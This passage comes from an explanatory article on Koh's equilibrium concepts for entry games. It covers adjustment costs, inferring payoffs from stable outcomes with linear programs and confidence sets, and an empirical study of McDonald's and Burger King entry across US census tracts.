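$$\sum_{\omega,\,t_{-i}}\psi(\omega)\,\pi(t\mid\omega)\,\sigma(a\mid\omega,t)\,\big[u_i(a,\omega)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\omega)+c_i(a_i,a_i')\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

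The added term is never negative, so every BSE without costs is still a BSE with them. The condition is also still linear in $\sigma$, so a linear program can still find the equilibria.

In the two-type game, two firms with the shock 0.6 both stay if leaving costs at least 0.4 a year, which makes the BNE stable. A firm with the shock −0.5 loses 1.5 a year when its rival is also in the market, so it stays only if leaving costs at least that much.

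| Yearly cost of leaving | Chance that both firms are in, in a BSE |
|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 to just under 1.5 | 0 to 1/4 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 to 1 |

A cost below 0.4 makes no difference to this chance only because the shocks take two values. Suppose instead that each firm's shock is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. Without costs, the two firms are never both in. If leaving costs $x$ a year, both can stay when each loses no more than $x$, which has probability $x^2$. A cost of 0.1 therefore allows both firms to be in at most 1% of the time, and a cost of 0.4 at most 16%. Small costs enlarge the set of stable outcomes only a little, which supports Koh's simplification in those cases.

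Costs also change what players learn from each other. In the informed-leader game, if entering costs at least 1 a year, firm 2 stays out even when it knows that the market is good. If leaving costs at least 2 a year, firm 1 may remain in a market that has turned out to be bad, so firm 2 can no longer conclude from its presence that the market is good. What firm 2 should infer then depends on how firm 1 came to be there, which an economist with data from a single date cannot see. Koh remarks that, for the same reason, the economist cannot determine from such data how large the costs are.

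### Players who disagree about what outcomes mean

An REE also requires all players to know the same, correct outcome function. Dutta and Morris (1997), in *The Revelation of Information and Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, split the corresponding assumption about asset markets into two parts, that traders agree with each other about prices and that they expect exactly one price in each state.

Dutta and Morris studied an economy with two traders and two goods that has a unique REE, in which the price reveals the state. If the traders have the same expectations but consider several prices possible in each state, there are infinitely many other equilibria. In these, the price is sometimes the revealing one and sometimes a single price that can occur in every state. Traders who see that second price cannot tell which state they are in, and given this uncertainty, the market clears at that price. Koh's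 outcome functions can be random, so his definition still assumes that players agree but not that they expect a single outcome.

Koh also considers the case where players don't agree on the outcome function, so each player $i$ has a personal one, $\delta_i$, which may differ from the true one, $\delta^*$. Koh argues that any reasonable equilibrium would still require that no player wants to deviate after anything that can happen under $\delta^*$, and that each $\delta_i$ predicts the frequencies player $i$ observes.

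He compares this with *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given the player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything the player observes during play. The beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if the player did something else, because the player never finds out.

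The informed-leader game shows the effect such mistakes can have. Suppose that firm 1 enters every good market and no bad ones, and firm 2 stays out of all markets, as in the BNE. Firm 2 sees firm 1 in half of all markets but never learns which markets are good. It might believe that firm 1 often misjudges markets, entering a share $r$ of the good ones and $1-r$ of the bad ones. This belief is consistent with what firm 2 sees, since it also implies that firm 1 is in half of all markets. When firm 2 sees firm 1 in a market, it then believes the market is good with probability $r$. If $r$ is between 1/2 and 3/4, firm 2 neither joins firm 1 nor enters empty markets. The BNE outcome then meets both of Koh's requirements, although it is not an REE.

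Firm 2 could discover its mistake by joining firm 1 in a few markets and finding that every one is good. A chain considering thousands of locations can afford such experiments more easily than a firm considering one.

It might not need them if it has its own research. Suppose that firm 2's research is right 80% of the time. Among the markets with favourable reports, firm 2 would expect to find firm 1 in a share $0.8r+0.2(1-r)=0.2+0.6r$. Firm 1 is in all the good markets and no others, so the true share is 0.8, which fits only $r=1$. So a firm that knows how accurate its own research is can work out how accurate its rival is by comparing that research with the rival's choices in many markets. The coffee chain that watches Starbucks could learn Starbucks's error rate this way, even though each neighbourhood settles only once.

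## Inferring payoffs from stable outcomes

The previous sections covered which outcomes are stable for given payoffs. Economists who study real markets usually face the reverse problem. They can see which firms are in each market but not what the firms earn there, and they want to know, for example, how much a rival's presence reduces a firm's profit. Because a definition of equilibrium determines which outcomes given payoffs can produce, economists can search for payoffs that could have produced the outcomes they see.

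Koh assumes that the economist has data on many independent, settled markets at one date. For each market, she knows the outcome $a$ and some characteristics $x$, such as whether local incomes are high. The *conditional choice probability* $\phi^x_a$ is the probability of outcome $a$ in markets with characteristics $x$. With enough markets, she can learn it by counting. She also assumes a formula for the payoffs and a distribution for the shocks, both of which may depend on unknown parameters $\theta$. The *identified set* contains every value of $\theta$ for which some equilibrium produces the observed probabilities for every $x$.

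This set can contain more than one value even with unlimited data, because the same payoffs can have several equilibria. The economist does not know the *selection rule* that determines which equilibrium the firms play, so different payoffs combined with different selection rules may explain the data equally well.

### From payoffs to frequencies

As in the entry game, firm $i$'s payoff from being in the market is $e_i+k_i a_j$, but the effect $k_i$ of the rival's presence can now differ between firms. The shocks $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and standard normal. Setting their standard deviation to 1 only fixes the unit of payoffs, since doubling all payoffs would not change any firm's decision. Suppose that $k_1=k_2=-1$, so a rival's presence lowers each firm's payoff by one standard deviation of its shock, and that each firm knows at least its own shock.

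With private values, the stable outcomes are then the pure Nash outcomes. Both firms are out if both shocks are negative, which happens in a quarter of markets. Both are in if both shocks are at least 1, which has probability $0.159^2$, or about 0.025. In all other markets, exactly one firm is in. If both shocks lie between 0 and 1, which has probability 0.117, either firm could be the one that is in. Firm 1 is alone with probability 0.304 if firm 2 always has priority in those markets, and 0.421 if firm 1 always has it.

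Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE) with private information gives different frequencies. Each firm enters if its shock exceeds the probability that its rival enters, and in equilibrium each enters with probability 0.36.

| Outcome | Stable play | BNE, private information |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm in | 0.250 | 0.410 |
| Only firm 1 in | 0.304 to 0.421 | 0.230 |
| Only firm 2 in | 0.304 to 0.421 | 0.230 |
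| Both firms in | 0.025 | 0.129 |

Under BNE, some firm regrets its choice in about 26% of markets. In 10% of markets, both firms enter and at least one loses money. In the other 16%, both stay out and at least one could make a profit by entering alone.

### From frequencies back to payoffs

Now suppose that the economist knows everything about the game except $k_1$, $k_2$ and the selection rule. She finds neither firm in 25% of markets, both in 2.5%, and each firm alone in 36.2%.

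If both parameters are negative, both firms are in exactly when $e_1\ge -k_1$ and $e_2\ge -k_2$. Writing $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, this gives

$$\Phi(k_1)\,\Phi(k_2)=0.025.$$

Many pairs satisfy this equation. For example, a weak effect on firm 1 fits if the effect on firm 2 is strong. The frequencies of the one-firm outcomes limit how unequal the effects can be. Firm 1 must be alone if its shock is positive and firm 2's is negative, and also if its shock is at least $-k_1$ and firm 2's is between 0 and $-k_2$. The total probability of these cases cannot exceed the observed 0.362:

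$$\tfrac14+\Phi(k_1)\big[\tfrac12-\Phi(k_2)\big]\;\le\;0.362.$$

Substituting the first equation gives $\Phi(k_1)\le 0.275$, so $k_1$ is at most about −0.60, and by the same argument so is $k_2$. Since the product $\Phi(k_1)\Phi(k_2)$ is fixed, neither factor can be below 0.091, so each parameter is at least about −1.33. The identified set is the part of the curve between (−1.33, −0.60) and (−0.60, −1.33), with the true values (−1, −1) in the middle.

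The economist can also rule out the other signs. If neither firm were harmed by the other, both would be in the market whenever both shocks were positive, which happens a quarter of the time. If firm 2's presence hurt firm 1 but firm 1's presence helped firm 2, some markets would have no stable outcome, because firm 1 would want to avoid firm 2 and firm 2 would want to follow firm 1. Normal shocks can take any value, so such markets would occur with positive probability, and no equilibrium would exist.

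An economist who assumes a selection rule gets a single answer, but it may be wrong. If she assumes that a coin toss decides which firm is alone whenever either could be, she finds the true values. If she assumes instead that firm 1 always has priority, the same data give $k_1=-1.33$ and $k_2=-0.60$, and she concludes that competition hurts firm 1 more than twice as much as firm 2.

### What variation between markets adds

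The example makes inference much easier for the economist because she knows the average profit of a firm that is alone and that the shocks are independent. Without that knowledge, she could explain the same data with no competition. Suppose a firm enters whenever its shock is above 0.29, whatever its rival does, so that it is present in 38.8% of markets. If the two shocks have a strong enough negative correlation, both firms are present in only 2.5% of markets, and all the frequencies match. Koh rules out this explanation in his application by assuming that the correlation is not negative, because conditions good for one burger chain tend to be good for the other.

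Differences between markets provide better evidence. Suppose a second group of markets has a characteristic, such as being near firm 1's warehouse, that raises firm 1's profit by 0.5 and has no direct effect on firm 2's. If the firms do not compete, firm 2 is present equally often in both groups. If $k_1=k_2=-1$ and a coin toss settles the ambiguous cases, firm 2 is present in 39% of markets in the first group and 33% in the second.

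Such a characteristic can also reduce the curve to a point. In the second group, both firms are in with probability $\Phi(k_1+0.5)\Phi(k_2)$, which is 0.049 at the true values. Dividing this by the 0.025 in the first group eliminates $k_2$ and leaves $\Phi(k_1+0.5)/\Phi(k_1)=1.94$. The ratio falls as $k_1$ rises, so only $k_1=-1$ fits, and $k_2=-1$ follows. This requires no assumption about the selection rule, but the characteristic must have no direct effect on firm 2.

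### When the firms' information is unknown

The economist may be unsure what the firms know. Koh assumes that the economist can specify the minimum that firms know in each kind of market, and that the data come from a rational expectations equilibrium (REE) under that information or some expansion of it. Koh's Theorem 4 shows that the economist gets the same identified set if she assumes the data come from a Bayes stable equilibrium (BSE) under the minimum information.

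This follows from applying Theorem 1 to each kind of market. A candidate $\theta$ can explain the frequencies through an REE under some richer information exactly when it can explain them through a BSE under the minimum information. The extra information can differ across kinds of market. Firms can also play different equilibria in markets that look the same to the economist, because the set of BSE is convex.

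Theorem 5 extends Koh's earlier comparisons of predictions to identified sets. The identified set under BSE shrinks or stays the same if the economist assumes that the firms know more. For any minimum information, the BSE set is contained in the identified set under Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE). If each firm knows at least its own shock, the BSE set equals the identified set under pure Nash equilibrium with complete information.

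Economists who study settled markets can therefore assume less than they often do. In the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) explains that researchers usually justify assuming complete information in entry games on the grounds that firms have settled into a long-run equilibrium and know their own and their rivals' profit functions in detail. BSE requires only that each firm know its own profit function.

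In the normal example, the identified set depends heavily on what the economist assumes the firms know. The table gives the lowest and highest values of each parameter that fit the same frequencies.

| What the firms know at least | Range of $k_1$ | Range of $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each its own shock | −1.33 to −0.60 | −1.33 to −0.60 |
| Firm 1 its own shock, firm 2 nothing | −1.96 to −0.29 | −1.95 to 0.46 |
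| Nothing | −2.34 to 1.03 | −2.34 to 1.03 |

If the firms may know nothing, the data restrict only their average shocks in markets with each outcome. In the 2.5% of markets with both firms, firm 1's average shock must be at least $-k_1$ for it to stay. The average of any 2.5% of a standard normal distribution is at most 2.34, so $k_1$ is at least −2.34. In the 36.2% of markets where firm 2 is alone, firm 1's average shock is at most $-k_1$. The lowest possible average for that share is −1.03, so $k_1$ is at most 1.03. The economist cannot tell whether the firms hurt or help each other.

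If firm 1 knows its own shock, it is in the market whenever that shock is above both 0 and $-k_1$. Since it is in only 38.8% of markets, $k_1$ must be negative, and at most −0.29. The sign of $k_2$ remains uncertain, because an outcome can be stable when firm 2 is unsure of its own shock. Firm 2 may now benefit from firm 1's presence even though firm 2's presence hurts firm 1.

Koh computed the identified sets for this game with 30 possible values for each shock and found the same pattern. The set was very large when the firms might know nothing and small when each knew at least its own shock. For each assumption about the firms' minimum information, the set was smaller under BSE than under BCE, and often much smaller.

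### Testing one candidate at a time

In most games, one cannot find the identified set with pencil and paper. Theorem 6 gives a test that a computer can apply to any candidate $\theta$. The candidate is in the identified set if and only if, for each kind of market $x$, there is a decision rule $\sigma^x$ that satisfies two conditions. The first is the obedience condition for BSE, with the payoffs and shock probabilities that $\theta$ implies for that kind of market. The second is *consistency*, which requires the rule to reproduce the observed probability of every outcome:

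$$\phi^x_a=\sum_{\omega,\,t}\psi^{x,\theta}(\omega)\,\pi^x(t\mid\omega)\,\sigma^x(a\mid\omega,t).$$

Once $\theta$ is fixed, the only unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma^x$. Both conditions are linear in them, so the test is a linear program. The selection rule needs no separate treatment because $\sigma^x$ gives the probability of each outcome in each state.

For example, take the informed-leader game, in which both firms have a shock of +2 in a good market and −2 in a bad one, with equal probability. The economist knows this but does not know $k$, the effect of a rival on each firm. She assumes nothing about the firms' information, and she finds both firms in 60% of markets and neither in the rest. Let $g$ and $b$ be the probabilities that both are in a good and a bad market. The two conditions are

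$$\tfrac12(g+b)=0.6,\qquad \tfrac12\big[g(2+k)+b(k-2)\big]\ge 0.$$

The obedience condition is easiest to satisfy if the firms are in as many good markets as possible, which means $g=1$ and $b=0.2$. The condition then becomes $1.6+1.2k\ge0$, so $k$ is at least −4/3. $k$ has no upper limit, because the firms would behave the same way if they benefited greatly from each other's presence.

Suppose that the true value of $k$ is −1 and that both firms read a trade magazine that recommends every good market and one bad market in five. An economist who wrongly assumes that firm 1 always knows the state of the market must apply the obedience condition to bad markets separately, which gives $b(k-2)\ge0$. Both firms are in more than half of all markets, so $b$ is positive and $k$ must be at least 2. She concludes that the firms help each other a great deal, when in fact they hurt each other. Her range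 for $k$ is narrower, as Theorem 5 implies, but it excludes the true value.

Koh states as a corollary that the same test works for pure Nash equilibrium with complete information. Other economists had already characterised the identified set for this case in different ways, and Koh's linear program gives the same set.

### From samples to confidence sets

In practice, the economist has a limited number of markets, so can only estimate the outcome frequencies. Horowitz and Lee (2019), in *Inference in a Class of Optimization Problems*, studied parameters restricted by unknown population averages and gave confidence intervals whose error they bounded for any sample size. Koh adapts their idea to games, but his guarantee holds only as the number of markets of each kind grows.

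The idea is that sampling error affects only the frequencies, so the economist first works out which frequencies are plausible. She then keeps every candidate $\theta$ that could have produced some plausible frequencies. Koh uses a 1987 method of Fitzpatrick and Scott to construct an interval around each estimated frequency. If there are $n^x$ markets of kind $x$, the interval is

$$\hat\phi^x_a\;\pm\;\frac{z(\beta/4)}{2\sqrt{n^x}},\qquad \beta=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/|X|},$$

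where $z(\tau)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\tau$, $|X|$ is the number of kinds of market, and $1-\alpha$ is the desired confidence level. The formula for $\beta$ makes each group of intervals wide enough for all of them to hold together. Different kinds of market have independent samples, so if each group covers its true frequencies with probability $1-\beta$, all of them do with probability $(1-\beta)^{|X|}=1-\alpha$.

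Koh's example has two kinds of market, with 400 and 600 observations, and a confidence level of 95%, so $\beta$ is 0.0253 and $z(\beta/4)$ is 2.4931. The intervals extend 0.0623 on either side of the estimates for the first kind and 0.0509 for the second. If both firms are in 40% of the first kind of market, the plausible range is 33.8% to 46.2%.

The economist then runs the linear program with the frequencies as additional unknowns that must lie in these intervals. The program remains linear because the frequencies are not multiplied by $\sigma^x$ in the consistency condition. She could instead use an ellipsoid around the estimates, which would make the program convex but not linear, and slower to solve. Koh proves (Theorem 7) that the candidates that pass form a confidence set that contains the whole identified set with probability at least $1-\alpha$ in large samples. This holds because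 every parameter value in the identified set passes whenever the true frequencies lie in the intervals.

The method also avoids a technical difficulty. The identified set in the normal example is a curve, which has no interior. Kaido, Molinari and Stoye (2019), in *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification*, show that some influential work on estimating identified sets makes assumptions that force the sets to have an interior, which rules out exact equations like the one for both firms being in. They also point out that economists can find the range of a single parameter, whatever the set's shape, by starting from a confidence region for all the parameters together, as Koh does.

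### How wide the intervals are

Koh checked the intervals by simulation. In each trial, he drew random probabilities for four outcomes in each kind of market, generated a sample, and recorded whether the intervals covered all the true probabilities. He ran 100,000 trials for each combination of 4 to 200 kinds of market and 100 to 10,000 observations of each kind. The 95% intervals covered all the true probabilities in 97.0% to 99.0% of trials, and the 99% intervals did so in 99.5% to 99.8%, so both are somewhat wider than necessary. He simulated only the outcome frequencies, so the simulations do not show how much larger than necessary the resulting confidence sets for payoffs are.

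The intervals are wider than necessary, especially for rare outcomes, because the formula uses 1/2 as the standard deviation for every outcome, which is right only for one that occurs half the time. The formula does still work if an outcome never occurs in the sample. Suppose the economist in the normal example has 1,000 markets of a single kind. The interval around 0.025 extends 0.035 on either side, more than three times as far as an ordinary 95% interval. It includes zero, so she cannot rule out that the firms are never in together, and the confidence set has no lower limit on $k_1$ or $k_2$. With 10,000 markets, the interval runs from 0.014 to 0.036. If the two parameters are equal, they must then lie between −1.18 and −0.88.

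### Searching for the whole set

The linear program gives only a yes or a no for each candidate. With a dozen parameters, an economist who tried candidates at random might never find one that passes. Koh therefore measures how badly a candidate fails. He lets the obedience conditions fail by an amount $q^x$ in markets of kind $x$ and finds the smallest amounts that make the candidate fit the data. The *criterion function* is their weighted sum,

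$$Q(\theta)=\min\sum_x w^x q^x,$$

where the weights $w^x$ are positive and the minimum is over all decision rules and all plausible frequencies. Koh's Theorem 8 shows that this problem always has a solution, that it is a convex program, and that $Q(\theta)$ is zero exactly when $\theta$ is in the confidence set.

The theorem also shows that solving the program for a candidate gives the slope of $Q$ there, wherever the slope exists. In the informed-leader example with known frequencies and nobody assumed to be informed, the candidate $k=-1.5$ violates the obedience condition by 0.1. The slope there is −0.6, because raising $k$ by one unit raises each firm's payoff by one unit in the 60% of markets where both are in. Raising $k$ by 0.1/0.6, or one-sixth, therefore removes the violation and gives the limit of −4/3 found earlier.

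The search for the whole set has two stages. A standard optimisation routine first follows the slopes of $Q$ to look for a point where it is zero. If the lowest value it finds is above zero, no parameters fit the data, and the economist has evidence against the model's assumptions. If it finds a point that fits, a *random walk* explores the area around it. The walk tries a random step from the current point, keeps it if $Q$ is still zero, and otherwise tries another. The steps get longer after a success and shorter after a failure.

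This avoids wasting time on points far from the set, but it works only if the set is connected, as Koh acknowledges. If two separate regions of parameter values fit, the walk could stay in one and never find the other, and its result would look more precise than the data justify. Starting from several points would reduce this risk, and Koh recommends doing so in the first stage to be sure of reaching the minimum.

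### Replacing the normal distribution with a few values

The linear program needs a finite number of states, but a normal shock can take infinitely many values. Koh replaces it with $N$ equally likely values, using Kennan's result on the best way to approximate a distribution with a given number of points. The values are those below which the shock falls with probability $1/(2N)$, $3/(2N)$, $5/(2N)$ and so on. With ten values, they are 0.13, 0.39, 0.67, 1.04, 1.64 and their negatives. If the two shocks are correlated, he gives different weights to different pairs of values. There is no proof that this is the best method for two shocks together, and the correlation comes out slightly lower than intended.

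To measure the error, Koh took frequencies from the continuous version of the normal example with $k_1=k_2=-0.5$. He then computed how far he had to relax the obedience and consistency conditions to make the true parameters fit with discrete shocks. The relaxation shrank as the shocks took more values and was modest with ten or more. He argues that the intervals around the frequencies are likely to cover the remaining error.

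How well this approximation works depends on the parameters and the sample size. If a rival's effect on a firm's payoff is −0.5, both firms are in 9.5% of markets under the normal distribution and 9% with ten values. If the effect is −1, the normal distribution gives 2.5%. Ten values give 4%, because a firm can stay in a market with a rival only if its shock is 1.04 or 1.64. With 10,000 markets of one kind, the upper end of the interval for this frequency is 3.6%, so the test would reject the true parameters. With 30 values, both firms are in 2.8% of markets, and the true parameters would pass.

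Koh's study of burger chains uses ten values per shock and covers about 55,000 markets of 128 kinds. The intervals for a group of average size extend about 0.09 on either side of the estimates, so an error of 0.015 matters much less. An economist with larger groups would need more values, and using 30 per shock instead of ten would give the program nine times as many unknown probabilities for each kind of market.

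### Predicting the effect of a change

Economists often estimate payoffs in order to predict what would happen if conditions changed, for example if a government subsidised entry. The predictions have to allow for the uncertainty about both the parameters and the equilibrium. For a given $\theta$, Koh finds the lowest and highest values of a quantity of interest $h(a,\omega)$, such as the number of firms in the market, that any BSE of the new game allows:

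$$\min_{\sigma}\ \text{or}\ \max_{\sigma}\ \sum_{\omega,\,t,\,a}\psi(\omega)\,\pi(t\mid\omega)\,\sigma(a\mid\omega,t)\,h(a,\omega),$$

subject to the obedience condition with the new payoffs. This is again a linear program. There is no consistency condition, because nobody has yet observed outcomes in the new game. Koh repeats the calculation for the parameter values in the confidence set and reports the lowest and highest results of all. To save time, he first groups the values into 2,000 or more clusters and uses one representative of each.

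Suppose a government in the normal example pays each firm 0.5 to be in the market, and each firm still knows at least its own shock. The economist knows only that $(k_1,k_2)$ is on the curve found earlier.

| | Before the subsidy | After the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm in | 0.250 | 0.095 |
| Only firm 1 in | 0.362 | 0.260 to 0.551 |
| Both firms in | 0.025 | 0.094 to 0.095 |
| Average number of firms | 0.78 | 1.00 |

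The economist can predict the number of firms almost exactly, although she doesn't know either parameter well. A pair of parameter values that makes firm 1 more sensitive to competition makes firm 2 less sensitive, and the two effects nearly cancel out. But she can say little about which firm will benefit. Her range for the probability that firm 1 is alone includes values well below and well above the present 0.362, partly because she doesn't assume the selection rule will stay the same.

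Koh's program assumes that the change doesn't affect the distribution of the shocks or the firms' minimum information. The firms may learn more than before, since BSE allows for any additional information. The assumption about the shocks would fail if the government subsidised only markets that the firms had avoided. Shocks in those markets would tend to be lower than average, so the subsidy would attract fewer firms than the program predicts.

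## The entry decisions of McDonald's and Burger King

Koh applied these methods to McDonald's and Burger King, treating each of the 54,940 urban census tracts in the contiguous United States in 2010 as a market. The outlet addresses come from Data Axle, a commercial database that spells company names inconsistently and sometimes lists one restaurant twice. Koh therefore counted all of a chain's records within a block of about 250 metres as one restaurant, and his totals closely match those from other sources. He counted a chain as having entered a tract if it had at least one outlet there. McDonald's had more than one in about 1.5% of tracts and Burger King in 0.3%, so treating entry as a yes-or-no choice loses little information.

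Of the tracts, 74% had neither chain, 15% had only McDonald's, 6% had only Burger King, and 5% had both. If the two chains had chosen their tracts independently, they would have shared only about 2%. Burger King was in a quarter of the tracts that had a McDonald's and in about 7% of the others. Both chains may choose the same good locations, so the economist has to separate the effect of location from the effect of a rival before concluding that the chains gain from each other's presence.

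### Stability or inertia

Koh's case for treating these outcomes as stable starts from how rarely they change. The table covers 1997 to 2019.

| Chains in the tract | Three years later: neither | Only Burger King | Only McDonald's | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Only Burger King | 9% | 87% | 0% | 4% |
| Only McDonald's | 6% | 0% | 92% | 2% |
| Both | 0% | 4% | 8% | 88% |

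If the overall three-year rates of 95% for McDonald's and 92% for Burger King stayed constant, about 71% of the McDonald's tracts and 57% of the Burger King tracts would still have the chain after 20 years.

Outlets with a rival nearby did not close more often than outlets without one. Burger King left 9% of the tracts where it was alone and 8% of those it shared, and McDonald's left 6% of the tracts where it was alone and 4% of those it shared. If chains often kept outlets they regretted because closing is expensive, we would expect outlets near a rival to close more often as leases end and equipment wears out. These closure rates are only weak evidence for stability, because tracts that attract both chains are probably better than average.

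Koh compares yearly sales with an opening cost of $1 million to $1.6 million, which covers only signs, seating, equipment and decor. According to the McDonald's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the company generally owns the land and building or holds a long lease on them, and franchise agreements generally run for 20 years. The trade publication 1851 Franchise puts a franchisee's total initial investment at $1.47 million to $2.73 million, citing the 2025 disclosure document.

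Profit is a better measure than sales. McDonald's disclosure document with its 2023 figures shows that US franchised restaurants with sales of $3 million to $3.4 million typically earned $762,000 to $903,000 a year before rent, royalties, depreciation, interest and income tax. Franchisees pay rent and royalties to the company, so these amounts are roughly what the chain as a whole earns from each restaurant before the cost of land and buildings.

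At an interest rate of 5%, an investment of $1.47 million to $2.73 million costs $74,000 to $136,000 a year. If none of the investment is recoverable, an outlet that earns less than this annual cost should never have opened, but it should stay open as long as it earns anything. A firm can therefore regret opening an outlet and still keep it open, but only if the regret is worth no more than 8% to 18% of a typical restaurant's earnings.

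The 20-year agreements may matter more over short periods. If their end dates are spread evenly over time, only about 15% end in any three-year period, so the three-year rates partly reflect contracts. Separating stability from inertia would require a model of when firms enter and leave. Another chapter of Koh's dissertation became *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (2022), which provides a framework for such models that also makes weak assumptions about players' information.

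### Do rivals learn from McDonald's?

Koh also chose this industry because competitors watch where McDonald's opens. He quotes a 2003 *Wall Street Journal* article reporting that many restaurants used to open next to a McDonald's to "piggyback on the No. 1 burger chain's market research".

More systematic evidence comes from other countries. *Learning and location* used detailed data on the sites of two leading hamburger chains in the UK. In four tests, learning from rivals explained the chains' choices within a market better than product differentiation or pre-emption (taking a site before a rival can). Yang (2020), in *Learning in retail entry*, also found learning from others, using a dynamic model of fast-food entry.

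However, chains can follow each other without learning anything. *Unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic games* (Igami and Yang, 2016), which studied hamburger chains in Canada from 1970 to 2005, pointed out that lucrative markets attract more entry, so firms appear to favour having more rivals. Koh's transition rates fit both learning and this explanation. Over three years, McDonald's entered 4% of the tracts where Burger King was alone and 2% of the empty ones, while Burger King entered 2% of the tracts where McDonald's was alone and 1% of the empty ones. Koh's model allows for both explanations, because the chains' shocks can be correlated and each chain can learn from the other's presence.

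### Payoffs and assumptions about information

If chain $i$ is in a tract, its payoff is

$$\beta_i\cdot x_i+k_i a_j+e_i,$$

where $x_i$ lists the tract's observed characteristics, $\beta_i$ gives their effects, and the rival's effect $k_i$ and the shock $e_i$ are as in the entry game. The two shocks are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation $\rho$ of at least zero. All effects are therefore in standard deviations of the shock. Each characteristic is a yes-or-no variable:

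- The tract has more than seven eating and drinking places.
- Income per person is above $25,000.
- The tract has low access to healthy food, meaning that at least 500 people or 33% of the population live more than half a mile from a supermarket or large grocery store.
- The chain has another outlet in an adjacent tract.
- The tract is more than 1,600 km from the chain's headquarters, which are in Chicago for McDonald's and in Florida for Burger King.

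Koh assumes that the first three have the same effect on both chains. The last two are specific to each chain and, like the warehouse in the normal example, shift that chain's profit without directly affecting the other's. Koh assumes that neither raises profit. Counting the last two once for each chain gives seven yes-or-no variables, and so 128 kinds of tract.

Both chain-specific variables are open to doubt. If a McDonald's in the next tract takes customers from a McDonald's here, it presumably takes some from a Burger King here too. Distance from headquarters seems to matter little. In a simple regression that ignores competition, a long distance lowers the chance that a chain is in a tract by 8 percentage points, but by only 1 point once Koh controls for the chain.

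Koh estimated the model under three assumptions about the minimum each chain knows. In the first, both chains may know nothing. In the second, McDonald's knows at least its own shock, while Burger King may know nothing. In the third, each chain knows at least its own shock. He considers the second the most credible, given McDonald's reputation for market research.

### The estimates

The table gives the lowest and highest values of each parameter in Koh's 95% confidence sets. The first two columns of results use Bayes stable equilibrium (BSE), and the last uses Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE).

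| Parameter | BSE, nothing assumed | BSE, McDonald's knows its shock | BCE, McDonald's knows its shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of Burger King on McDonald's | −1.83 to 1.62 | −0.89 to −0.14 | −4.85 to −0.17 |
| Effect of McDonald's on Burger King | −1.81 to 1.22 | −1.19 to −0.25 | −3.98 to 0.72 |
| Constant, McDonald's | −1.64 to 0.32 | −1.46 to −1.04 | −1.53 to 0.29 |
| Constant, Burger King | −2.38 to 0.44 | −1.48 to −0.76 | −1.65 to 0.62 |
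| Own outlet nearby, McDonald's | −1.24 to 0 | −0.56 to −0.25 | −1.11 to 0 |
| Own outlet nearby, Burger King | −1.44 to 0 | −0.53 to 0 | −1.23 to 0 |
| Far from headquarters, McDonald's | −1.23 to 0 | −0.26 to 0 | −1.10 to 0 |
| Far from headquarters, Burger King | −1.41 to 0 | −0.52 to 0 | −1.03 to 0 |
| Many eating places | −0.31 to 1.87 | 0.82 to 1.21 | 0.51 to 1.76 |
| High income | −1.02 to 0.75 | −0.54 to −0.18 | −1.16 to 0.14 |
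| Low access to healthy food | −0.71 to 1.31 | 0.25 to 0.54 | −0.37 to 1.31 |
| Correlation of shocks | 0 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.99 |

If Koh assumes nothing about the chains' information, the only signs he can determine are the ones he imposed. He can't tell whether the chains hurt or help each other.

If McDonald's knows its own shock, the chains reduce each other's profits, although they share more tracts than chance would suggest. In a group of tracts where McDonald's could make a profit 20% of the time if it were alone, the presence of a Burger King would lower that to 16% if the effect is −0.14 and to 4% if it is −0.89. The sign of the effect is therefore much clearer than its size. Both chains do better in tracts with many eating places, lower incomes and low access to healthy food.

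The correlation between the two chains' shocks determines how much Burger King can learn from seeing McDonald's in a tract. Suppose McDonald's is in the fifth of otherwise identical tracts where its shock is highest, with an average shock of 1.4. If the correlation is 0.7, a Burger King with no other information should expect its own shock in those tracts to average 0.98, compared with 0 across all tracts. This higher expected shock outweighs the competition unless the effect of McDonald's on Burger King is more negative than −0.98. Burger King may therefore find a tract more attractive because McDonald's is there, even though McDonald's takes some of its customers.

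### When no parameter values fit

If each chain knows at least its own shock, the confidence set is empty, meaning that no parameter values fit the data. Stable outcomes are then the same as pure Nash outcomes with complete information, so the common assumption of pure Nash play with complete information does not fit the data either.

The set remains empty when Koh drops the sign restrictions. It also remains empty when he raises the confidence level from 95% to 99.99%, which widens the intervals around the outcome frequencies by about a third, so sampling error is unlikely to be the cause. A lack of equilibria is not the cause either, because stable outcomes always exist if the two competition effects have the same sign.

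At least one assumption must therefore be wrong, but the empty set doesn't show which. Koh suspects that the chains know less than the model assumes. He tried a version in which each shock is the sum of a part common to both chains, such as local tastes, and a part specific to the chain. If each chain knows at least its specific part, some parameter values do fit. Perhaps neither chain knows the common part exactly.

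The empty set could also come from the yes-or-no variables. A tract with eight eating places and one with eighty count as the same kind, although the second is probably much better for both chains. In the model, this difference can only come from the shocks, which are assumed to have the same distribution in every kind of tract.

Another possible cause is the grid of ten values for each shock. If both chains know their shocks, a chain is willing to be in a tract alone if its shock is above some threshold. With only ten values, the predicted share of empty tracts jumps whenever a threshold passes one of them. An uninformed Burger King decides based on its average shock, so its behaviour can vary more smoothly. The grid therefore restricts the assumption that fails, that both chains know their shocks, more than the one that succeeds, that Burger King is uninformed. Koh's check on the grid used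 a simple example, not the burger data.

A newer study, Koh's *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022, revised 2026), makes these explanations more plausible. It applies pure Nash equilibrium to McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's in 2019, with each chain having no outlets, one, or at least two. This time some parameter values fit. At those values, rivals' outlets lower each chain's payoff, and the correlation between the chains' shocks is at least 0.96. The study lets the chain-specific shocks vary continuously and sorts tracts into only 16 kinds. But it also uses an easier test, which requires only that no outcome occur more often than the model's probability that it is an equilibrium. Parameter values can pass this test and still fail the full one.

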